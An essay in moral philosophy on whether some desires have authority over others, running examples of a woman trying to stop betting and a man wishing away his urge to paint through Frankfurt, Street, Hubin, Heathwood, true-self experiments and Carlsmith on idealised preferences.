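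In some conflicts, neither side is deeper than the other. Levy imagines a diner who judges that she ought to choose the soup over the salad, and also that she ought to choose the salad over the soup, while knowing that she can't have both. On Street's view, such a direct conflict means she has made neither judgement. But then she seems to have no reason to choose either dish, though both are cheap and nourishing. A gambler who was evenly and openly divided about whether her urge should count would be in the same position, and she would get no guidance from the view.

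### Love and volitional necessity

Frankfurt's later work also begins with the agent's contingent concerns, but gives love the role that Street gives judgement. The lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right* (Frankfurt 2005) defend this starting point with a regress argument. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference. To know whether something is important, we must therefore already know whether the difference it makes is important, and so on without end. Frankfurt thinks that only what a person actually cares about can stop the regress. She can't work out what she *should* care about until she has answered the factual question of what she *does* care about, and if she suspended all her convictions to be neutral, she would have no way to begin.

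Something can be important to an agent without her being aware of it. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about their health. But the regress argument is less conclusive than Frankfurt suggests, because his opponents can reply that the regress stops at things that are important in themselves, such as the relief of agony. He needs a further reason for thinking that it can stop only at a fact about the agent.

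Frankfurt's best example is parental love. Children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and this love does not usually come from noticing that the children are exceptionally valuable. He argues that love is a source of reasons rather than a conclusion from them, since loving someone partly means treating the fact that an action would do her good as an especially compelling reason to do it. *Frankfurt and Romantic Love* lists the features that he considers necessary to any kind of love: a disinterested concern for the beloved's good, attachment to that particular individual, identification with the beloved, and the absence of choice.

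Frankfurt uses the term "volitional necessities" for love and other things that people cannot help caring about. Elsewhere he describes a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give her child up for adoption. When the moment comes, she cannot bring herself to do it, although she has discovered no new argument and nobody is holding her back.

An addict may also be unable to do what he has decided to do, so inability alone can't confer authority. Frankfurt answers that the mother does not want to be able to overcome her love, whereas the unwilling addict would welcome being able to overcome his craving. Mara is like the addict in this respect. If she failed to sign the register that bars her from betting sites, she would be disgusted with herself the next morning, but the mother might well be relieved that she failed to do what she had decided.

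Suppose Tomas has wanted for twenty years to lose his longing to paint. Someone offers him a pill that would end it, and he accepts, but then he finds that he can't swallow it, and he is glad. On Frankfurt's later account, this would be good evidence that he loves painting and that his wish to be rid of the longing never had the authority he gave it. The 1971 theory rules out this conclusion because it always gives authority to the second-order volition. But if Tomas swallowed the pill without hesitating, the later account would give him no reason to regret it.

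Bratman thinks love also raises a difficulty for Street. As Mitchell-Yellin reports, Bratman borrows Sartre's example of a young man who must either look after his sick mother or join the Free French. The man can decide to fight without thinking someone else in his position would be wrong to stay at home. If he had based his decision on a judgement about what is most valuable, he would apparently have to think the other person would be wrong. Similarly, parents whose love for their children shapes their whole outlook do not think strangers are mistaken for not sharing it.

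Mitchell-Yellin replies by distinguishing valuing something from judging it valuable. He judges that a life of meditation on a mountaintop is worthwhile, but he doesn't feel drawn to it and isn't sad to miss it. Following Samuel Scheffler, he takes valuing to include that judgement, certain emotions, the belief that those emotions are appropriate, and a motivation to act. The judgement commits him only to respecting people who choose the mountaintop, just as Sartre's young man expects others to respect his choice. On this proposal, an agent's outlook consists of the judgements of worth that she also lives by. This seems a sensible compromise because it doesn't require Mara to care about everything she thinks good or to approve of everything she feels strongly drawn to.

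### Reasons to keep a desire

If contingent desires can give people reasons, can they also give people reasons to keep those desires? Shemmer approaches the question through an argument by the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, of which Derek Parfit gave a shorter version:

1. A desire cannot give someone a reason to keep that same desire.
2. A desire that gives no reason to keep it cannot give a reason to do what would satisfy it.
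3. Therefore, no desire gives anyone a reason to do what would satisfy it.

Shemmer accepts the second premise for the same reason that arose in the discussion of Bratman's policies. If a woman's desire to play chess gave her a reason to play but no reason to keep the desire, she could rationally will away the desire, and with it her reason to play. But when all else is equal, it is irrational to will away a reason one knows one has.

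That leaves the first premise, which Dancy does not argue for. Parfit does, by considering someone who wants to be in pain in the future. If desires could give people reasons to keep them, this person would have a reason to go on wanting future pain, and Parfit thinks that is clearly false. Shemmer answers that only desires the agent endorses give reasons. Most people have a standing policy of ignoring passing desires that would bring them discomfort later, so a desire for future pain would give them no reason to do anything. In Shemmer's view, an intuition Parfit formed from ordinary lives is poor evidence about the rare person who would endorse such a desire.

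Shemmer's conclusion does not commit anyone to acquiring more desires, because a reason to keep a desire is not a reason to acquire it if the reason depends on already having the desire. He compares the agent to a community that votes to admit a new member, who can then vote for her own continued membership. A man who adopts a child because he endorses his desire to be a father gives himself a reason to be a father, and to want to be one. His identity is "causally contingent but normatively grounded". This answers Smith. The citizens of Leningrad might never have loved their city, but their love for it gives them a reason not to replace that love with a love of Berlin.

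Frankfurt's example of someone who idly wants to flick away a crumb, and would not mind losing the desire, counts against the second premise. If her desire gives her even a slight reason to flick the crumb, it seems to do so without giving her any reason to keep the desire. Thirst is similar, since a thirsty person would usually be as happy to stop being thirsty as to drink. Shemmer considers the suggestion that a desire gives someone a reason only to satisfy it *or* get rid of it, and objects that this provides no reason to satisfy it. That may be the right result for the desire to flick a crumb, but his argument is more convincing for desires that a person would be sorry to lose, such as the desire to be a father.

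The argument also clarifies what it is for a desire to be discredited. If Mara could rationally will her urge away on an evening when nothing else counted against it, the urge would give her no reason to bet. But whether she could do so *rationally* depends on whether the urge already gives her a reason, so the argument connects the two questions without answering either. Every endorsed desire supports itself in the same way, so we cannot use self-support to decide which of two endorsed desires should give way.

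### Acting for values one does not yet hold

The views described so far rely on an outlook the agent already has, but people often try to acquire a different one. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), considers a student who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music. She does not love it yet and may need small bribes to sit through a symphony. Her reason for listening can't simply be the value of the music, which she barely grasps, or the bribes, which she hopes to stop needing. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value the agent will appreciate only later. The student regards her present reasons as defective by the standards of the person she is trying to become.

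Callard's account fits Mara better than the picture of a settled outlook. She may not yet enjoy quiet evenings, and she knows that people who enjoy them don't need a blocker. On this account, her wish can have authority over the urge because she is moving from one way of valuing things towards another, even if most of her habits still belong to the old one.

Mara will also relapse. White (2023), in *Backsliding and Bad Faith*, discusses Samantha, who has resolved to stop apologising when she isn't wrong but still does it when tempers rise. He distinguishes how she thinks of herself from the broader self that shapes how situations look to her, and a tense conversation still looks to her like an occasion for an apology. White thinks her apologies are her own actions rather than mere movements that happen to her, but her disappointment afterwards shows that her resolution has already changed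 her. This sets her apart from someone who says "that's not who I really am" and doesn't intend to change. By the same reasoning, the bets Mara places after deleting the blocker are her own, but they do not show that her wish was insincere.

White adds that an aspirant may discover that her aspiration was naive, misguided or not worth the sacrifice. Tomas could be such an aspirant. For twenty years he has been trying to become a man who does not care about painting, and he treats every visit to a gallery as a relapse. If a wish had authority simply because a person was trying to change in that direction, his would have as much authority as Mara's. Callard can answer that aspiration is a kind of learning, and that Tomas, unlike the music student, may find that there was nothing to learn. But then the authority comes from a value that the aspirant gets right or wrong, not from her outlook.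 Asking whether the later self is satisfied is too weak a test, because Tomas might be entirely content once he had got rid of his longing. Joe Carlsmith also thinks that some of these questions are partly a matter of choosing whom to become.

### Why the urge does not discredit the wish

Mara's urge to bet and her wish to be rid of it conflict with each other, so a theory of authority should explain why the wish discredits the urge and not the reverse. Part of the explanation is that an urge need not involve any view about what counts as a reason. Mara's wish expresses the judgement that betting has nothing to offer her, which bears on whether the urge counts as a reason. The urge makes her want to bet without implying that this judgement is wrong.

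That can't be the whole explanation, because on some evenings she does judge that she has reason to bet. But her morning judgement lasts better than her evening one. In *The Politics of the Self*, Lenman quotes the philosopher C. I. Lewis's description of consistency as "the non-acceptance now of what we shall later be unwilling to adhere to". By this standard, Mara should not accept her evening judgement, since she will reject it by breakfast. Her morning judgement passes, even though she deletes the blocker at night. She acts against her wish then, but she doesn't give it up, since she would probably still refuse a pill that prolonged the urge for a year.

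This answer is better than any Frankfurt's hierarchy could provide, and it doesn't assume that mornings have special authority. It also leaves open which attitude is discredited in other cases. Suppose Tomas admires his niece's drawings, thinks his parents were wrong to sneer at his brother's music, and believes that people should spend some of their time on things that do not pay. His low opinion of painting then conflicts with much of his outlook, and scrutiny discredits that opinion rather than the longing.

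But suppose he holds none of these views and painting is as isolated in his outlook as betting is in Mara's. Scrutiny must then have the same result for both wishes. Street could accept this and say that a friend who felt sorry for Tomas would be judging him by the friend's own values. That is consistent, but the view then explains the contrast between Mara and Tomas only when their outlooks differ in how isolated these wishes are.

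### The coherent fanatic

Gibbard's coherent Caligula is like Tomas but has a much worse aim. Street accepts that, by her test, he has reason to torture people. She argues in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that a perfectly coherent Caligula would be so unlike any human being that our reactions to real tyrants are a poor guide to him. Actual tyrants usually have friends they would protect and wrongs they resent, and their cruelty may fail scrutiny from the standpoint of those attitudes.

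*A Dilemma for Streetian Constructivism* asks whether an agent always has a reason not to do what is morally wrong for him. If he does, Street must conclude that some of Caligula's atrocities are not wrong, since he has no reason to refrain from them. If he doesn't, the paper argues, her view is no longer a distinctive theory about the nature of morality. Frankfurt would choose the second option. He denies that immorality is a failure of reason, and points out that people do not respond to sinners as they do to fools. On his view, we can condemn Caligula and stop him without supposing he reasoned badly.

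The dilemma is more damaging to a theory of morality than to an account of which desires have authority for a particular agent. Caligula has no inner conflict, so his case doesn't involve one desire discrediting another. A more troubling case is a fanatic who feels a flicker of pity for a prisoner and wishes he didn't. Everything else he believes supports that wish, so on Street's view his pity gives him no reason to spare the prisoner, and losing it would count as progress. The case of Huckleberry Finn raised the same problem for Frankfurt and Bratman, and Street can avoid it only if the fanatic has some other concern that supports his pity. Frankfurt at least allows that the fanatic might find himself unable to give the order to harm the prisoner.

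Coherence can also be hard to find when a person's desires change over time. Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a milder pain on another day. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's point that if he starts to mind as soon as Tuesday begins, his earlier and later selves are effectively at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. Each self may be coherent on its own, but to decide whose desires have authority for the man, we would need a standard that neither outlook supplies by itself.

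### Scrutiny and dispositions to choose

A defender of the dispositional account would like to describe scrutiny as something the agent is disposed to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* makes this look possible by describing constructivism as the view that normative truths consist in what agents would agree to "under some specified conditions of choice". We could then say that Mara's wish has authority because she would choose to keep it after comparing it with her other commitments.

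But this replaces scrutiny with a prediction about what would survive it. A traveller might say she has to get to Rome, hear that only a plane will get her there in time, and still refuse to admit that she has any reason to board one. Street would say either that the traveller has made a mistake by her own standards or that she never really judged that she had to go. Street wouldn't conclude from the refusal that the traveller has no reason to fly. People can be disposed to persist in a mistake as well as to correct it, so their dispositions alone don't show which response withstands scrutiny.

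We could instead describe a desire's place in an outlook by what it depends on and what depends on it. Mara's wish to lose the urge would probably lapse if her other concerns did, whereas the urge would remain. A dispositional account can allow these facts, since they concern only how some of her dispositions would change if others did. They would give dispositions another way to differ, besides strength, trigger and object. But Tomas's wish may depend on his fear of his father just as Mara's depends on her concern for her sister. Her concern gives her a reason for her wish, whereas his fear may only keep his wish going. To distinguish the two cases, we have to ask whether one attitude gives the agent a reason for another, and that was the kind of judgement we hoped to explain.

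Mitchell-Yellin regards this as a strength of Street's theory. It starts with judgements about value and ends with facts about reasons, so it never has to derive what someone should do from a purely psychological description. He mentions Michael Ridge's argument that Street's view reduces to a more familiar subjectivism, like Bernard Williams's, on which people's reasons depend on their desires. If Ridge is right, scrutiny might be a matter of dispositions after all, but Street's view would lose what distinguished it from full-information theories.

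Berker shows that even a complete description of the agent's judgements would not by itself establish what she has reason to do. Suppose Mara's neighbour judges that Mara has conclusive reason to move to the coast, and Mara can do so only by selling her flat. According to the neighbour's judgement, Mara then has a reason to sell, but it doesn't follow that she has one. When the judgement is Mara's own, we are inclined to conclude that she does have a reason to sell, although the two judgements have the same form. This conclusion rests on the assumption that a person's own outlook has authority over what she should do. Many people will accept that assumption, but no list of Mara's dispositions to choose contains it.

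## The view that no desire has special authority

If no list of Mara's dispositions includes the authority of her own outlook, that authority may not exist. Sceptics hold that when two desires conflict, one prevails because of some ordinary feature such as its strength, and that nothing more happens when one desire seems to discredit another. They then have to explain why something more seems to happen.

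### Worth losing but still worth something

Hubin's *Irrational Desires* (1991) defends a view of this kind about basic desires, which are desires that do not derive from other desires. Wanting a drink of water is normally basic, but wanting to turn on the tap to get one is not. Hubin calls a basic desire "rationally impotent" if it does nothing to make acting on it rational. He argues that philosophers have given no good reason to think that any basic desire is impotent, as long as satisfying it is logically possible.

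He does allow us to criticise a desire for its effects. If wanting to watch the late show every night gets in the way of things that matter more to someone, she has a reason to get rid of the desire. But as long as she has the desire, it counts in favour of watching. Similarly, Mara would be better off without her urge to bet, since she loses money and sleep because of it, but it doesn't follow that the urge gives her no reason to bet.

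Philosophers who disagree often complain that some desires are unintelligible. Richard Norman borrowed Elizabeth Anscombe's example of someone who wants just a saucer of mud, and argued that this desire gives her no reason to act unless she can say what is desirable about having the mud. Hubin grants that we might not understand such a person, but he thinks we could still understand why it was rational for her, given her desire, to pick up the saucer. If the complaint is that nothing further justifies her desire, the same is true of everyone's desire to avoid pain.

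Parfit complains that some patterns of concern, such as indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, are arbitrary. Hubin replies that things are arbitrary only from some point of view, and that for any set of desires we can easily construct a standard that rejects it. Mara's urge and her wish to be rid of it each look arbitrary from the standpoint of the other. To favour one over the other, a critic would have to show that reason requires its standpoint, as Smith and the constitutivists tried to do.

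Hubin makes two concessions in his notes. He leaves open whether a basic desire can be "rationally enfeebled", so that it gives a weaker reason. Since one desire can discredit another just by weakening the reason it gives, his argument does not entirely rule out discrediting. He also admits that fleeting desires "unsupported by any real values we hold" may give no reasons, and that "intrinsic valuing" might be a better name for the state he has in mind. But then sceptics need to explain how valuing differs from mere desire without appealing to authority.

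### Wanting one thing more

Perhaps a desire with authority is simply one for something the agent wants more. Heathwood (2019) notes in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* that if wanting something more depends only on what she would be disposed to choose, we can apparently rank her desires but not say how much stronger one is than another.

Ranking desires by choice can also give strange results. Heathwood borrows a case from Fred Feldman in which Lois, at a museum, overhears visitors saying how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and so comes to want not to be eaten by one. She would give up more to satisfy this desire than almost any other she has that day, yet she knows that dinosaurs are extinct and feels nothing about it. By the same measure, Mara's strongest desire at any time is the one she would then choose to satisfy, whether that is to bet or to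 be free of the urge, and the measure gives no reason to prefer one time to another.

Burdman distinguishes several dimensions of a desire's strength and thinks that only our practical purposes make one more relevant than another. This gives sceptics a more flexible account. There may then be no general answer to what Mara wants more. Her urge recurs more often and may feel more intense, but she may value the object of her wish more highly. Friends who say she really wants to stop may be choosing the dimension that matters to them, for instance because they are deciding whether to lend her money. If they say Tomas really wants to paint, they may instead be judging by how intensely he feels the longing.

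Only one of Burdman's dimensions, how much a desire moves someone to act, is close to a disposition to choose. Felt intensity concerns dispositions to feel, and it can mislead. Burdman cites an experiment in which smokers reported stronger cravings when they expected to be able to smoke soon. If cravings for betting are similar, part of what Mara feels at nine in the evening may come from knowing she can bet on the phone in her hand.

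On Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory, as Burdman summarises it, someone desires a thing intrinsically, or for its own sake, if she construes it as a reward. This means that representing the thing helps to produce signals in her brain's reward system that drive learning. A stronger desire makes its object a greater reward. Desires are therefore not dispositions to choose or to feel, and Heathwood notes that on Schroeder's view even a creature that by its nature could not move or feel might have them.

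This could explain the contrast between Mara and Tomas without appealing to authority. Suppose Tomas wants to lose his longing only as a means to his father's approval, but wants to paint for its own sake. If losing the longing would no longer win him that approval, he has no reason left to want to lose it. But Mara may likewise want to lose her urge only as a means to saving money and sleeping better, and her brain may treat betting as a large reward. Her intrinsic desires for what she loses by betting could still be stronger overall, in which case they would outweigh the urge without discrediting it. Burdman also has doubts about the theory itself. It seems to imply that no desire is ever conscious, and he thinks a desire's power to shape learning is only one of the things people mean by its strength.

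### Stability

Two equally strong desires can differ in stability, which Sayre-McCord and Smith call robustness. Someone may want to watch late-night films as much as she wants to play the guitar, and find it hard to choose between them, even though only her desire to play would survive much reflection. This stability is a disposition of the desire itself, not a disposition to choose.

Sceptics might say that we defer to stable desires because they tell us what a person is like. Sayre-McCord and Smith describe a student who comes home from college every couple of months with new ideals. On one visit she is a vegetarian and a socialist, on the next a vegan and a communist, and soon after a libertarian who eats meat. Her parents could reasonably wait a while before changing what they cook.

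But the student may have good reasons each time she changes her mind, so her latest desire could deserve more weight than an older one that nothing can change. If Mara had been betting for ten years and had wanted to stop for only three weeks, stability would probably favour her urge to bet. This is not a problem for Sayre-McCord and Smith, who do not treat stability as a source of authority. On their view, Mara's urge and Tomas's wish may both be part of who they are, as an addict's craving is. Sceptics can accept this without accepting Sayre-McCord and Smith's further view that agents have reasons their desires may fail to reflect.

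### Attraction

Heathwood's own proposal starts from an ambiguity in the word "want". He takes an example from Justin Gosling, who imagines longing, after a morning's work, to go out and smell the country flowers. A note arrives from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed, and Gosling goes with a sinking heart to comfort him. He chooses freely, so in one sense he most wants to visit, but in another sense he doesn't want to visit at all. Heathwood calls the first sense behavioural, because it requires only that a person be disposed to try to get something. The other sense requires genuine attraction: the prospect must appeal to her, and she must tend to view it with pleasure. He argues that only satisfying genuine attractions makes a person's life go better.

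Attraction involves dispositions to feel, so the broader form of the dispositional account can include it. Heathwood insists that the feeling is part of how the person relates to what she wants, not something added to a behavioural desire. He leaves open whether attraction always motivates her to act. The man who turns on radios has no such attraction, so he gains nothing by turning them on.

This account may also explain why a friend would be sorry if Tomas stopped longing to paint. The prospect of painting attracts him, whereas he may want to lose the longing only in the way someone wants to obey a rule he grudgingly accepts. But Tomas also feels ashamed after an afternoon with borrowed paints. Heathwood holds that guilt and shame involve being repelled by what one has done, and so include a genuine desire not to have done it. Whether painting is good for Tomas would then depend partly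 on how ashamed he is.

Mara resembles a smoker Heathwood describes, who resolves to quit. For a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly, but his desire not to smoke wins every time. If we went by his choices, he had a good month, since he always got what he most wanted, but he would say it was terrible. Heathwood adds that if the man had died of an unrelated aneurysm at the end of the month, he would have been better off smoking. Mara's first month with the blocker might also be bad, and worth enduring only for the sake of later months.

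That seems right about the month, but it doesn't tell Mara which desire to follow. In another of Heathwood's cases, two friends both badly want the last slice of pizza, and one pretends to be full so the other can have it. She acts against her own interest and never regrets it. The pizza's appeal to her shows what she gave up, but it doesn't show that she should have eaten it.

### Expected satisfaction and links between desires

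One argument for giving Mara's wish authority is that she can expect more satisfaction from a life without betting. If satisfaction means pleasure, this argument depends on how she is disposed to feel when she gets what she wants. Burdman agrees that such feelings can reveal what someone wants. Someone who has been telling herself she doesn't care about a promotion may discover from her joy at getting it how much she wanted it. But a depressed friend may still want her to do well without being able to enjoy the news, so pleasure is not a reliable measure of desire.

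Alternatively, satisfaction might mean getting what one wants, added up over a whole life. That total depends on what actually happens as well as on what the person wants, so it is not a disposition. It gives a simple explanation of why Mara should stop. On most evenings, betting satisfies one of her desires and frustrates several others.

Parfit showed what is wrong with relying on total desire satisfaction. He imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug that makes her wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, the drug has no pleasant or unpleasant effects, and Parfit gives her an ample supply. She now satisfies one more strong desire every day, but it is hard to believe that he has done her a favour. Parfit suggested counting only global desires, which concern a person's life, or some part of it, as a whole.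 Mara's global desire may be for a life without betting, but Tomas's may be for a life without painting. Sceptics would also have to explain why only global desires should count, when they had hoped to give no kind of desire special standing.

Sceptics could instead point to how a desire is linked to the agent's other desires. Mara's wish to lose her urge serves her desires to save, to sleep and to stop lying to her sister, but the urge serves hardly any of her other desires. These links are relations between desires, not further dispositions to choose, though they affect how an agent's dispositions would change together. Street was interested in whether one attitude supports another as a reason, but sceptics need only ask which desires help or hinder others.

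On this account, Mara's wish wins because many of her other desires support it. But if someone offered her a bet that wouldn't affect her savings, sleep or honesty, those desires would give her no reason to refuse, and her urge would count in full. In Tomas's case, the links between desires may also support the wrong one, since he has arranged his career and his Sundays around not painting. None of these features gives Mara's wish more authority than Tomas's if the two cases match in the relevant respects. Sceptics therefore have good reason to look for the explanation in the people who judge the cases.

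### Experiments on the "true self"

People often speak of someone's true self, meaning the deepest part of her, as opposed to a surface self picked up from society. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested whether people's moral views affect what they attribute to someone else's true self. In their first study, 130 participants read about people who had changed for the better, for the worse or in a morally neutral way. The stories included a "deadbeat father" and a "jerk boyfriend", and each described the person as different from the reader in almost every way. Participants said whether the change reflected the person's true self, his surface self or neither, and rated the true self's role on a nine-point scale. They were more likely to attribute a change to the true self when it was for the better.

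The second study, with 201 participants, compared how liberals and conservatives judged changes that fitted either liberal or conservative values. Each group was more inclined than the other to see the true self in changes that fitted its own values. This matters more for the debate about authority, because it suggests that observers rely on their own values rather than simply recognising goodness on which everyone agrees.

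The effect in the first study was very large, with a partial eta squared of 0.39 for the forced choice and 0.33 for the ratings. Partial eta squared measures how much of the variation in answers a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factors. In the second study, partial eta squared was only 0.04, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.11.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans after registering their plan. They removed names and genders from the stories and let participants describe themselves as politically independent. The effects in the first study were smaller than before, at 0.20 and 0.22, but still substantial. The political effect rose to 0.35, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.41. Lee and Feldman had changed the rating scale and the political categories in that study, so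 the size of the increase is hard to interpret, but the effect is now much better supported. They also report that earlier studies with similar designs found that people across cultures and age groups tend to see the true self as good.

However, observers do not treat everything bad as foreign to a person. The replicators' *Reply to decision letter #372* reports that participants rated neutral changes lower on the true-self measure than either good or bad ones. Observers apparently see a moral change in either direction as deeper than a neutral one. Conformity explains little of the pattern, since the correlations between true-self attributions and perceived social norms were weak, mostly between 0.07 and 0.30.

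Observers' moral views also affect what they think other people value. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) argue that beliefs about the true self explain this effect and similar effects on judgements of happiness, weakness of will, and praise and blame. Faraci and Shoemaker, in *Good Selves, True Selves*, relate the theory to their finding of an asymmetry between praise and blame when a deprived childhood has left someone morally ignorant. Observers might well also be selective about when Tomas's harsh upbringing counts against his wish.

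### The debunking argument and its limits

*Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) uses this research to argue against the tradition that began with Frankfurt's hierarchy. Knobe describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people think the craving is not part of her true self. He then reverses the case, so that Sandra feels a visceral aversion to heroin but wishes she could lose it and fit in with friends who use the drug. She rejects her aversion just as the original Sandra rejects her craving, yet people tend to think the aversion is part of her true self.

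Knobe concludes that people's verdicts depend on whether they think the desire is for something good. Mara is like the original Sandra, and Tomas is like the Sandra who wishes away her aversion. The reversal therefore supports the suspicion that our verdicts on Mara and Tomas reflect only what we think of gambling and painting. In a community that considered painting sinful, people might congratulate Tomas on losing his longing. If our verdicts would be the same whether or not any desire had authority, they are not evidence that some desires do.

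This is a good argument against relying on our reactions to Mara and Tomas, but it has limits. Participants answered questions about the true self, and a person's deepest desires may not be the ones she should follow. We could decide that a man is cruel at heart and still think he should ignore his cruelty.

Moral approval does not explain every verdict either. In a third version, Sandra keeps staying up to read about one subject, although whenever she reflects she concludes that she ought to major in another. Knobe reports that most people locate her true self in the unreflective desire. This counts against Frankfurt, but it also suggests that observers with no moral preference between two desires still find some other difference between them.

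A bias in judging other people also doesn't show that no desire has authority for the agent. Jurors may be too lenient towards defendants they like, but it doesn't follow that nobody is guilty. When Mara installs the blocker, she is deciding what to do, not guessing at a stranger's true self. She may still share the bias, since Lee and Feldman cite research in which people tend to see their own true selves as good too. Perhaps she disowns the urge only because she thinks betting is bad. But on Watson's view that is how a desire loses its authority, so the experiments threaten Frankfurt's theory more than Watson's. They still create a problem for Watson's side, because liberals and conservatives each seem to find their own values in other people, and they cannot both be right where those values conflict.

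### Telling Mara that her urge counts

Suppose a friend offers Mara a free bet that could do her no harm. She refuses and says that her craving gives her no reason to accept. Sceptics who accept Hubin's view must say she is mistaken, because on that view the craving gives her some reason to accept, even if she has a stronger reason to refuse.

Heathwood draws a similar conclusion about how well a person's life goes. He thinks that if Parfit's addict is genuinely attracted to the drug or its effects, the addiction benefits her, "even if the addict wishes not to have the addiction". To make this easier to accept, he points out that her habit causes no illness, expense or worry, so it is more like a new food or hobby she has come to love than an ordinary addiction. The comparison is fair with respect to side effects, but people who come to love a hobby do not usually wish to be rid of it.

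Sceptics can reply that Mara's wish counts too. Accepting the free bet would satisfy her urge but frustrate her desire not to act on it, and if that desire is stronger, she should refuse. This reply may well give the right advice, but it implies that she gave something up by refusing, like the man in Watson's example who chooses celibacy but regards it as a loss. Mara sees herself as more like the other man, who thinks he loses nothing. Sceptics could explain her insistence that she gave nothing up as a way of strengthening her resolve, but then they must say it is false.

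Sceptics also have to accept that the verdict could change with the strength of Mara's desires. If someone made her urge stronger and kept supplying her with free bets, she would have more reason to accept them, and on Heathwood's view her life might go better as long as betting still attracted her. She could object that she had been trying to prevent exactly this, but sceptics would treat her objection as one more desire to weigh against the urge.

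## Whether counterfactual choices pick out one set of ideal preferences

Suppose we had a list of what Mara would choose under every possible condition, including when she was rested or exhausted and after she had reflected for a week or a thousand years. Her idealised preferences would be somewhere on the list, but we would still have to work out which ones they were. She would gladly give up betting under some conditions and gladly bet every night under others.

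We can't shorten the list by keeping only the conditions that leave her values unchanged. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is drawn to the view that idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for a person, but he doubts that they can supply an authoritative standard. He explains the problem with an imaginary robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written the goal of maximising paperclips into one part of its code. We could make Clippy cleverer and better informed and check that this part stayed the same, but then we would have no need to idealise Clippy, because we could read its goal in the code. People seem to have no separate part that contains their values. Their values, beliefs and habits of thought are tangled together, and idealising was meant to get settled values out of that tangle.

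Some procedures clearly don't count as idealisation, such as a blow to the head that leaves someone wanting to eat bricks. Carlsmith considers selecting the right procedure without reference to the agent's attitudes, by her actual attitudes, or by her idealised attitudes.

### One procedure for everyone

Full information is the obvious candidate for a procedure that suits everyone. A person who knows everything has nothing left to learn about the world, and if there are no independent facts about value, she can't be wrong about those either. Carlsmith finds this argument appealing, but he points out that a mind able to hold all the facts would be nothing like a human one. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world contains intricate patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrored machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain the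 appeal of these patterns, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, and he admits that they are probably not conscious.

Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he were enhanced in the same way. But he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or just developed values alien to his own. We would not decide whether to put down a sick dog by asking what the dog would want if it had a brain the size of a galaxy, and it is unclear why we should treat people differently.

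A novel might regularly turn altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too regards it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had shown her a better way to live. Full information presumably includes the novel, so a full-information theorist has to side with the egoist she would become.

Perhaps persuasion is suspect when it would have worked whatever its content, as when a brilliant orator could have talked someone into anything. But the novel would pass this test, because it works through its content. The test would also cast doubt on the Leningraders' love of their city, since they would have grown attached to Berlin in much the same way if they had grown up there.

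An agent who knows every fact may still form different preferences depending on the order in which she learned them. The facts also won't resolve conflicts among her desires, because if ordinary knowledge can't settle what she should want for its own sake, complete knowledge can't either. Philosophers often add a process called reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. But someone still has to decide how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. In physics we can favour simple theories because they have tended to be true, but a subjectivist thinks there is no independent truth about value for simple principles to match.

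### Letting the agent choose the procedure

If the world doesn't single out a procedure, perhaps the agent does. Mara, for example, might trust a long talk with her sister more than a night at a casino. But a person can be as divided about procedures as about anything else. Carlsmith compares this to a group that can't agree on a voting rule and decides to settle the matter with the best voting rule. What someone would choose may also vary with the weather, her breakfast or the last book she read, and treating one of these choices as her real plan and the others as noise takes some interpretation.

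A settled preference about procedures is just another attitude, as Watson said of Frankfurt's second-order volitions. Relying on it would also imply that a person can't be wrong about procedures, yet people often lose faith in a way of thinking when they see what it would make them give up. Some people would choose to stop inquiring early and keep their illusions permanently. Saying that they would choose differently if they were better informed already appeals to their idealised attitudes.

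This third option seems circular, because we already need a procedure to find out which procedure an idealised Mara would choose. A partial fix is to require that a procedure produce someone who would choose that same procedure. Carlsmith thinks this requirement is too easy to satisfy, because anyone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make her grateful for the brainwashing.

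Another way is to add checks. Ten copies of Mara could think for a thousand years, and ten more could review each step. But a hundred copies might catch a mistake that ten had missed, and one can question any choice of where to stop checking. One of Carlsmith's readers suggested taking small steps instead, first removing obvious problems such as danger and exhaustion, and then letting each improved self choose the next improvement. This is probably how a sensible person would begin. The reader conceded that the hard questions about which idealisation is best would remain after the obvious problems were fixed.

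### A model with two self-endorsing procedures

A small invented model shows how little the requirement of self-endorsement achieves. In the model, *s* is Mara as she actually is, *I(p, s)* is the self that procedure *p* would produce from her, and *R(x)* is the procedure that self *x* would choose to trust. Procedure *p* is self-endorsing if *R(I(p, s)) = p*, meaning the self it produces would choose to trust it.

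Mara could go through either of two procedures. In the first, argument, she spends a year in a quiet house hearing and answering the best arguments about how to spend her evenings. In the second, immersion, she spends a year betting in good company, paying close attention to what every win and loss is like, while someone else covers her losses. Nobody lies to her in either procedure. Suppose the results are as follows.

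| Procedure *p* | What *I(p, s)* prefers | *R(I(p, s))* | Self-endorsing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | To lose the urge to bet | Argument | Yes |
| Immersion | To keep the urge and go on betting | Immersion | Yes |

Each resulting self can explain where the other went wrong. The Mara who argued thinks the other got hooked, while the Mara who immersed herself thinks the other condemned a way of life she knew mainly from descriptions.

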